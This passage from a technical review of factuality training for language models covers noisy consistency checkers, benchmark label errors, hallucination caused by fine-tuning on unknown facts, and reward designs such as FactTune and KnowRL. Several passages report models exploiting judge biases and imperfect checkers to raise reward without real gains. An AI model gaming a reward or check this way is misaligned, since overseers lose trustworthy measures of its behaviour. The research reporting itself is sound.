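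Wrong rejections did less harm in these experiments. Even when the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A generator trained against an incomplete knowledge base could similarly learn to name only the actors listed there for a film. It would avoid the penalty but leave out true facts.

Cai and colleagues got a less reassuring result when the share of correct answers that were rejected depended on the answer's format. That share was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and 20% of wrong answers were accepted. Training on these labels without a correction lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, even though the two error rates summed to less than 1 for every format (1 − a − b > 0). With their correction, the score rose to 31.9.

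Such a correction may not help with errors that a knowledge base and a generator share. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the version of the correction that needs only b failed even with the true error rates. Labels from a knowledge base written by a language model could cause the same problem.

### How much of this applies to factuality

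None of the training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe used a factual-consistency checker as the reward, so the evidence for expecting the same damage in factuality training comes from other tasks.

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a language model judged answers against a list of criteria. A weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones, as measured against a panel of stronger models. Despite these fairly low error rates, the share of newly credited criteria that were actually unmet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Consistency checkers also read free text and accept or reject it, so a similar drift seems likely when the checker is weak.

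Even with the strong judge, other judges that didn't use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. The better judge did not make up for a poor list of criteria, and for the same reason, a perfect consistency checker cannot make up for a false source.

A weakness in a test or judge does harm only if the generator happens to exploit it often enough for training to reinforce it. In one study, programming tests that let wrong solutions pass raised the training reward without lowering accuracy on other tests, and the share of these wrong acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

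Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a and b separately on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training. This is more informative than testing the checker once on a fixed benchmark. Egashira and colleagues showed that replacing the checker with a perfect one for some of the steps can also help. Using the perfect checker every tenth step prevented most of the loss in the cases where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. For factual claims, the perfect checker would have to be a careful person, which would be expensive.

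### Errors in the benchmarks

A developer usually estimates a and b by comparing a checker with human labels, but those labels contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had four large language models label every example and explain their verdicts. If a model's verdict differed from the human label and three automatic judges approved the model's reasoning, two of the researchers inspected the example.

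Seo and colleagues inspected 344 examples and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The mislabelled and ambiguous examples are about 16% of the larger sample from which the 344 came. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they had already removed many unclear claims and balanced the labels. They may also have missed errors, since they did not inspect examples where all four models agreed with a wrong label.

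Most of the corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported", because the number of supported examples rose even though the ambiguous ones had been removed. A checker that rightly accepted these claims would have seemed to have a high a when measured against the old labels.

The corrections changed the ranking of nine checkers. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Its score, the average F1 across the two labels, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but three larger models gained more. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

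The correction procedure may have favoured the larger models, because it could only change a label to one that a large language model had proposed, and such models often make similar judgements. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had proposed labels, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it. Still, two researchers had to agree on every correction, so MiniCheck's original second place was probably too high.

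MiniCheck's main weakness was claims that require several steps of reasoning. To address it, Seo and colleagues had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it and answer the question from another article. Repeating this produced chains of facts, and the model wrote claims from them. They made negative examples by removing some of the supporting articles or changing a detail in the claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter checker, ClearCheck, on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI.

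| Test | ANLI only | ANLI and multi-step examples | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover (claims that combine Wikipedia articles) | 75.6 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| CoverBench (complex claims, some about tables) | 58.5 | 66.0 | 59.3 |
| All 14 benchmarks | 81.1 | 83.8 | 81.2 |

The extra examples helped most where the model had been weak and did no harm elsewhere. But both versions in the table were also trained on reasoning written by a much larger model. When Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on the labels alone, it scored 80.9 overall, no better than the version without the multi-step examples. The new data seems to have helped only when combined with the written reasoning.

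### Disputes about what counts as support

For the 159 ambiguous examples, there is no agreed label to restore. Seo and colleagues sort them by the main reason for the dispute.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, and the source gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The claim reports an apology, and the source quotes "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" |
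| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The claim gives 1000, and the source gives 1000.3 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

In one football example, the claim follows from the article only if "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same club. A model treated both as names for Manchester United and labelled the claim "supported". An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably choose "unsupported", and one who knew it might do the same if the instructions forbade outside knowledge. The disagreement is about how much outside knowledge a reader may use, so reading the article more carefully wouldn't settle it.

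The labels a model gives also depend on its instructions. Seo and colleagues used one prompt that told the model to accept a claim if the document strongly implies it, and another that told it to use only information from the document and included nine worked examples. On the examples with knowledge ambiguity, o1 labelled 84% of claims "supported" with the first prompt and 53% with the second. There are only about 32 such examples, and the worked examples in the second prompt may explain part of the change, but a difference this large would noticeably affect a reward based on these labels.

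If the checker allows no outside knowledge, the generator gets more reward in training for copying the source's words than for using familiar synonyms. A checker that allows any outside knowledge may accept a claim because it is true, or because the checker classifies it as true, and the label then no longer measures consistency with the source. A workable compromise is to accept other names for the same person or thing but require the source to support everything else in the claim. Claims that remain disputed under this rule are better left out of the reward.

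## Fine-tuning on facts from a knowledge base

Fine-tuning a model on Wikidata questions can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, even when every training answer is correct. This happens mainly when the training questions ask about facts that the model didn't already know.

### Four grades of knowledge

Several researchers had suspected that a model learns to make things up when developers train it to state facts it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, the collection of questions made from Wikidata triples. They first developed a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to find out which answers the model knew.

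SliCK grades each question by how many of the pretrained model's 170 answers match the answer key. The model gets the question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions about the same relation. For each prompt, it gives one "greedy" answer, in which it always picks the most probable next word, and 16 answers in which it picks among likely words at random.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example question and listed answer | Share of training questions |
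|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 34% |

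"Unknown" only means that the model never produced the listed answer. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that didn't match the key, ten were paraphrases of the listed answer or were more or less specific than it. The Unknown grade also includes faulty questions, as Li's hardest tier did, and the question about Benedict is ambiguous. Even so, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the model could recall few of these facts.

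### The cost of learning unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and tested it on questions about other entities. Each row in the table represents a training set whose questions all have the same grade. Accuracy over all test questions is low because about a third of them are Unknown.

| Training questions | All test questions, best point in training | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, after 50 passes |
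|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After training for 50 passes on correct answers to Unknown questions, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before, as the last column shows.

Unknown facts lowered accuracy only late in training, because the model learned them much more slowly than known ones. With a training set that was half known and half unknown, test accuracy peaked within the first ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. As the model learned the unknown examples, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

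A simple linear formula fits the results of all the mixtures well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples).

Learning the Unknown half of a mixed set should therefore cause a drop of about four points, which is close to the observed drop. Models also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" made a model worse at "Who founded Y?". The drop on these other kinds of questions was at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in the training set.

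A developer can avoid most of this by stopping early or by leaving out the Unknown questions. Another option is to keep them but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with the mixed set, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best point in training and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% of all questions with the original labels to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

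Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the highest overall accuracy, higher even than training on HighlyKnown questions, which cover the facts the model knows best. Most of the gain came on other MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy reached 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. The model seems to need training in recalling facts that it only partly knows.

### A cleaner measurement

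Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated the loss of old facts. They took 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from EntityQuestions, about the countries of places, the capitals of countries, and the languages and countries of origin of artworks. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions, so nearly every wrong answer after training concerned a fact the model could previously recall.

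When the model trained on only the known facts, it answered 95.8% of the held-out questions correctly. With the unknown facts added, accuracy reached 93% in the first passes, then fell to 78.0% as the model learned those facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model only partly knew, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. Training on only HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on them from about 16% to under 5%, while the mixed training set left it at 14%. A developer who keeps only HighlyKnown facts may therefore make weakly stored ones even harder for the model to recall.

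### Two remedies

If the model should learn the new facts, the developer can use self-distillation, which penalises it for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format. They freeze a copy as the "teacher" and continue training the model, the "student", on known and unknown facts together. The loss is

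L = L_task + λ · L_distill,

where L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The second term is the average over token positions of

τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) ).

Here z stands for the scores each model gives to every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ was 1, and the temperature τ, which controls how strongly the comparison focuses on the most likely tokens, was 0.5.

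The two terms conflict on a new fact, because the student has to raise the probability of an answer that had a low probability under the teacher. The student still learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
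| The same, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that limit how much the weights change instead of the output, and the best kept 83.4% of the held-out facts. In a related experiment, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position was enough, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no benefit. The penalty seems to work by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as the possible countries for a city.

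The other remedy is to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts. The paper's figures contradict a remark in its appendix that training the whole attention block is not restrictive enough.

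Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. A judge model preferred the tested model's answers to reference answers in 38.8% of cases before training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training. Accuracy on factual questions fell from about 82% to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

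These differences agree with the main experiment but are much less certain. The factual test had 229 questions, so the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation is 13 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 86.9% after its third pass, the highest score in any run, before declining. Stopping there would have protected the facts equally well, though the answers might have been somewhat worse, since their quality peaked a pass later.

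### Habit, capacity or interference

One explanation of the forgetting is that the model learns to answer without using its stored knowledge, because fine-tuning rewards it for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering. If so, the damage should be about the same whatever the new facts are about.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found good evidence that models learn to answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar training examples were answered. They trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, selecting the unfamiliar ones so that the right answer was always B or C. The model then chose B and C more often on unfamiliar test questions. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions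 became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions had no such effect.

But these experiments explain how a model responds when it hasn't learned the answer. The model had learned which country Milan is in, so the experiments can explain its later mistake only if training also makes the model worse at telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

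A second explanation is limited capacity. If the model's memory is nearly full, new facts displace old ones, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts of any kind. A third explanation is interference, in which the model may store similar things in similar ways, so that learning about one place changes its outputs about similar places. The damage should then depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

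### Invented places

Real facts can't easily separate these explanations, because unknown places tend to have names that look like those of known ones. Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because they were concerned that wholly invented triples would represent only a small part of what models encounter as new, and that a false statement about a real person would overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the second problem by inventing places and assigning each to a real country.

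Some of the places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In two intermediate sets, random characters replaced one or two parts of each made-up name. The question was always "Which country is X located in?" The table gives each set's average similarity to real cities, measured as the cosine between their internal representations before fine-tuning, and how many percentage points accuracy on known facts fell from its peak.

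| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 facts | Loss after a million facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 | about 4 |
| Two parts random | 0.58 | 3.8 | |
| One part random | 0.64 | 7.2 | |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 | about 39 |

The model learned all the invented facts in both the name-like and the identifier sets, even with a million facts, so the identifiers didn't do less damage to old facts simply because they were harder to learn. With identifiers, the model learned a million new facts and lost few old ones, which is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit. Inventing the country names as well made almost no difference, so the damage depended on how similar the new places were to the old ones, and hardly at all on how similar the answers were.

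Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each place x has a vector k_x, its key, and each country y has a direction u_y in the output. A training step on a new place j with country a changes the score of country y for an old place h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions, and angle brackets denote the dot product. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two keys overlap. The old fact is lost when Greece overtakes Italy. Over M new facts, the risk grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, S = Σ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩².

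### What interference leaves unexplained

Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to rankings. It correctly ranks the four kinds of names at 10,000 facts but seems to misrank the million identifiers. With the similarities in the table, S for a million identifiers is at least 1,000,000 · 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Part of the 0.45 may be something that all the model's representations share and that causes no interference.

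The results rule out a habit that spreads to every question, but the model could still have learned one that spreads only to questions that look alike. A model can easily recognise identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee and confine a new habit to questions that contain them. It can't do this with Bergadena, which looks like the name of an ordinary town.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which some or all of the people for one attribute, such as the university, were new. A small share of new people did little harm if the training set still included known people for that attribute, but the same number caused severe forgetting if it didn't. The names were of the same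 kind in both cases, so similarity between names doesn't predict this difference.

Practice on known examples may counteract the interference. Dang and colleagues suggest another mechanism. They found that a model trained on new facts pays less attention to the person's name and relies more on the rest of the question. The errors spread most readily to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored the attention to names and much of the accuracy. This mechanism could also help explain why learning about locations damaged answers about founders, which is hard to attribute to similar names alone.

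It is also unclear whether the model has lost the old facts or only has more trouble recalling them. A model can store a fact but fail to state it, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost answers may be failures of recall.

### Reference documents or the model's own text

All these experiments used short questions with a single answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) studies longer texts: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. It compares training a model on Wikipedia text with training it on its own writing about the same subjects, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

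A language model splits each text into atomic facts, and a filter removes some of them. The external filter is MiniCheck, which keeps a fact if the Wikipedia article supports it. The internal filter is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes while processing a claim) to predict whether the claim is supported. Another language model then joins the remaining facts into a new text. If none remain, the model trains on a refusal instead. Every version of a training text contains the same number of facts, so that text length doesn't affect the comparison.

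The table gives the percentage of facts in new biographies that Wikipedia supported, again according to MiniCheck.

| Training text | Facts kept | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia | The first ones in the text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | Approved by the probe | 66.9 | 42.6 | |
| Model's own text | A random selection | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
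| Model's own text | Approved by MiniCheck | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text | Approved by the probe | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

For all three models, training on Wikipedia's facts worked about as well as, or worse than, training on a random selection of the model's own claims, although many of those claims must have been false. On plot summaries, training on Wikipedia text made two of the models less accurate than they were before training. The likely reason, which Gekhman and colleagues found for short answers, is that Wikipedia contains many details the model has never learned, and training on them encourages it to supply details it hasn't learned about other people too.

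The probe beat MiniCheck in every column, even though Wikipedia supported fewer of the facts it kept. On the other subjects, its lead ranged from almost nothing to about 8 points. The probe learned from MiniCheck's labels on a separate set of subjects, so it still needs a knowledge base and a checker, though only for a few hundred subjects. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* nevertheless describes the probe's verdicts as the model's "beliefs". For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, so the table has a gap.

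Some of the probe's advantage probably comes from vagueness. The claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only MiniCheck accepted, and vague claims are easier to support. All the trained models also wrote much less. Before training, Mistral's biographies contained about 63 facts each, of which roughly 19 were supported. After Mistral was trained on its own text with the probe, they contained about 10, of which roughly 8 were supported, and it refused to write 29% of the biographies. Training made false statements much rarer but also cut the number of true ones by more than half.

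This method can't teach a model about subjects it knows nothing of. At best, the model learns to refuse questions about them. To add new facts to the weights, a developer has to train on facts the model doesn't know and limit the damage, for instance with self-distillation.

A true label is therefore not always useful for training. Training on "Benedict is in Hubbard County" may help a model that has partly learned this fact and harm one whose earlier training never included it. A knowledge base can supply true labels, but their usefulness has to be measured on each new model before it is trained.

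## Rewarding answers that a knowledge base supports

A developer can let a model write its own answers, check them against a knowledge base and reinforce the best-supported ones, instead of training the model to copy facts. The model then practises stating things it could already say, so this training is less likely to teach it to state facts it never learned.

### Preference pairs scored against Wikipedia

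Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built an early version called FactTune, which later papers often use for comparison. It works as follows:

1. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people.
2. A small checker gives each biography a *FActScore*, the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports.
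3. A program pairs up the biographies of the same person and marks the one with the higher score as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so there are up to 13,320 pairs in total, minus ties.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

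The table gives the average number of facts in biographies of 59 other people.

| Version of Llama 2 | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate all the sampled biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| FactTune, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| FactTune, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Chat version with FactTune (Wikipedia) | 19.9 | 4.1 |

The method in the third row uses no knowledge base. A model answers a question about each fact 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This removed as many errors as using Wikipedia did but didn't increase the number of correct facts.

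The first row is a weak baseline, because Llama 2 learned to imitate biographies that the older Llama 1 had written. The chat version is a fairer baseline, and FactTune cut its errors by 37% while hardly changing the number of correct facts.

Human raters found 58% of the facts correct in biographies from the Llama 1 baseline and 85% after FactTune, so the gain wasn't just an artefact of the automatic checker. But the raters also had to check facts against the Wikipedia article, so they would have accepted its mistakes.

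The gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on preference pairs of biographies. Nearly all the training methods it tried made new biographies more accurate, but nearly all did poorly on other tests, such as questions with false premises.

### The KnowRL reward

FactTune scores only the finished text. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and it can contain false statements even if the answer is right. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward the facts in the reasoning as well as the answer. They took questions from three existing collections and matched the people, places and works in them with Wikipedia articles. Training then repeats these steps:

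1. The model writes several responses to a question, each with its reasoning and its final answer in separate tags.
2. GPT-4o-mini checks the M atomic facts in the reasoning in the same way. The result v(f) is 1 if Wikipedia supports fact f and 0 otherwise.
3. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the final answer is right, wrong or a refusal.
4. A program adds up the reward, and GRPO compares it with the rewards of the other responses to the same question.

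The reward is

R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact, with r_fact = (1/M) · Σ v(f_j).

The format term is 1 if the tags are in order and −1 otherwise. The term r_correct is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the reasoning contains no facts, r_fact is 0.

Suppose a response has the right format and Wikipedia supports four of the five facts in its reasoning. It earns 3.8 if the answer is right, 2.8 if it refuses to answer and 0.8 if the answer is wrong. The fact term ranges only from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a refusal in the same format, even if Wikipedia supports every fact in its reasoning.

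### When answering pays

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a question is right. If the other two terms are the same whether it answers or refuses, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

and refusing earns 1. Answering therefore pays only if 3p − 1 > 1, which means p > 2/3. A model that is right 60% of the time earns more by refusing.

If the reward is c for a right answer, r for a refusal and w for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the probability of being right is above a threshold of (r − w) / (c − w). Other projects have chosen very different thresholds, probably not always deliberately.

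| Reward | Right | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| KnowRL with refusals punished | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the reward in *TruthRL* (2025), and the fourth is the reward for short answers in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). Under the fourth reward, answering is never better than refusing. A model trained on it still answers many questions, which *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes to training also favouring small changes in behaviour.

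In KnowRL, the fact term can move the threshold. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than (2 + f_r − f_a) / 3, where f_a is the supported share of the reasoning when the model answers and f_r is the share when it refuses. If a refusal has no facts in its reasoning, f_r = 0. With f_a = 0.6, the threshold then falls to 47%, so the fact term can favour guessing.

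GRPO also weakens the two-thirds rule, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has three refusals and one answer. If the answer is right, the verdict rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and its advantage is about +1.73. If it is wrong, they are −1, 1, 1 and 1, and its advantage is about −1.73. In the original reward, a wrong answer is twice as far from a refusal as a right one, but the division removes this difference. In such a group, answering therefore has a positive expected advantage once p exceeds one half. The threshold stays close to two thirds in large groups where almost every response is an answer.

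A reward for refusing can also stop a model from learning. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that occurs with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals get the highest reward. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have found the right answer with practice.

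### Three hundred hard questions

Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that language models often get wrong. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. After KnowRL training, its wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67% and its refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. Its share of right answers stayed at about 1.7%.

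In whole questions, 61 wrong answers disappeared and 61 refusals took their place.

| Training | Right | Refused | Wrong | Average of r_correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 61 | 234 | −0.54 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 122 | 173 | −0.14 |
| TruthRL reward | 4 | 113 | 183 | −0.21 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23 | 27 | 250 | −0.59 |

The model refused more often, as the reward encourages, but not nearly often enough. It still answered 178 questions and got only 2.8% of them right, when answering should raise the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 67%. The training questions came from other collections and were probably easier, so refusing may have been the better choice less often during training.

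For the supervised baseline, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on correct reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model got 23 questions right, more than four times as many as KnowRL, but also had the most wrong answers. It did slightly worse on KnowRL's measure, shown in the last column, than the model without further training.

The supervised model gave 18 more right answers than KnowRL, but also 77 more wrong ones, or about four extra errors for each extra right answer. It is the better choice if only right answers count. If wrong answers count too, and a refusal neither helps nor harms, it is better only when a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. That may hold for a quiz but is unlikely to for medical advice.

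These results come from a single answer per question. When Ren and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, KnowRL reduced wrong answers from 62.5% to 48.3%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20. The TruthRL reward, which doesn't check the reasoning against Wikipedia, reduced them to 50.7%.

A 14-billion-parameter version of the model changed in a similar way. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 83.0% to 68.3%, refusals rose from 13.3% to 26.3%, and right answers rose from 11 to 16 out of 300. On ChineseSimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, the published error rate fell by only two percentage points. The other published scores imply a drop of five points, so the starting error rate may be a misprint.

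### What the fact term adds

KnowRL combines a knowledge base with a reward for refusing, and either could have reduced the errors. Ren and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward. The table gives the results as percentages, and the percentage of right answers is calculated from the other two.

| Reward terms | SimpleQA: right / refused / wrong | ChineseSimpleQA: right / refused / wrong |
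|---|---|---|
| Format | 2.0 / 24.0 / 74.0 | 5.7 / 20.0 / 74.3 |
| Format and facts | 2.0 / 17.3 / 80.7 | 7.3 / 17.3 / 75.3 |
| Format and correctness | 2.0 / 37.3 / 60.7 | 4.0 / 55.0 / 41.0 |
| All three | 1.7 / 40.7 / 57.7 | 6.7 / 35.0 / 58.3 |
| All three, refusals punished | 1.0 / 20.3 / 78.7 | 7.0 / 8.7 / 84.3 |

Adding only the fact term to the format term led to 20 more wrong answers on SimpleQA. The fact term gives no credit for refusals or for reasoning without facts. The model refused less often but did not answer more questions correctly.

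Adding the fact term to the correctness term reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA by three points, or nine questions, which could easily be chance. On the Chinese questions, it raised wrong answers by 17 points and right answers by less than three. The last row is consistent with the thresholds, because a guess can't score lower than a refusal when wrong answers and refusals both earn −1. The lower error rate therefore depended on the reward for refusing, and these results don't show that checking the reasoning against Wikipedia contributed to it.

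The fact term may have helped with reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 39.4% with the format term and 47.5% with the fact term added. The complete method, which uses all three terms, scored 36.9%, below the untrained model's 40.9%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), which reran several of these methods, found a more basic problem when it used the KnowRL reward on free-form prompts. The fact term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and an ordinary question doesn't come with one. The model also never wrote the expected tags, so only the judgement of the answer still gave a useful signal. This doesn't invalidate the original experiment, in which Ren and colleagues matched each question with articles beforehand, but a developer with other prompts would have to do the same.

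### A reward for each sentence

KnowRL gives the whole response a single reward, so training can make a false sentence more likely if the rest of the response is good. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) label each sentence of the reasoning separately. An existing checker compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question and returns 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of these labels.

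GRPO turns the total into an advantage A, and a further rule adjusts it for each sentence:

- If A is positive and the sentence contradicts the evidence, its words get −A.
- If A is negative and the evidence supports the sentence, its words also get −A, which is now positive.
- In all other cases the words keep A.

Suppose a response to the Super Mario question has an advantage of −0.58 because it ends with the wrong country. A sentence in its reasoning that correctly names Nintendo as the publisher gets +0.58 if the evidence mentions this. Training then makes that sentence more probable and the rest of the response less probable.

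Li and Ng trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on a test of choosing the correct answer from two rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, truthful answers rose from 26.4% to 41.1% and accuracy on the two-answer test rose from 36.7% to 67.1%.

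Much of this improvement could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, since scores on mathematics also rose sharply, from 35.7% to 75.5% on one test. A better comparison is with a version trained on the same questions using only the reward for the final answer. The method with sentence labels did better than this version throughout training, and better than one that added the factuality reward without changing the advantages of individual sentences. Li and Ng report these comparisons for only one model and two tests, but they give better evidence than KnowRL that checking the reasoning helps.

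### Correcting an answer before training on it

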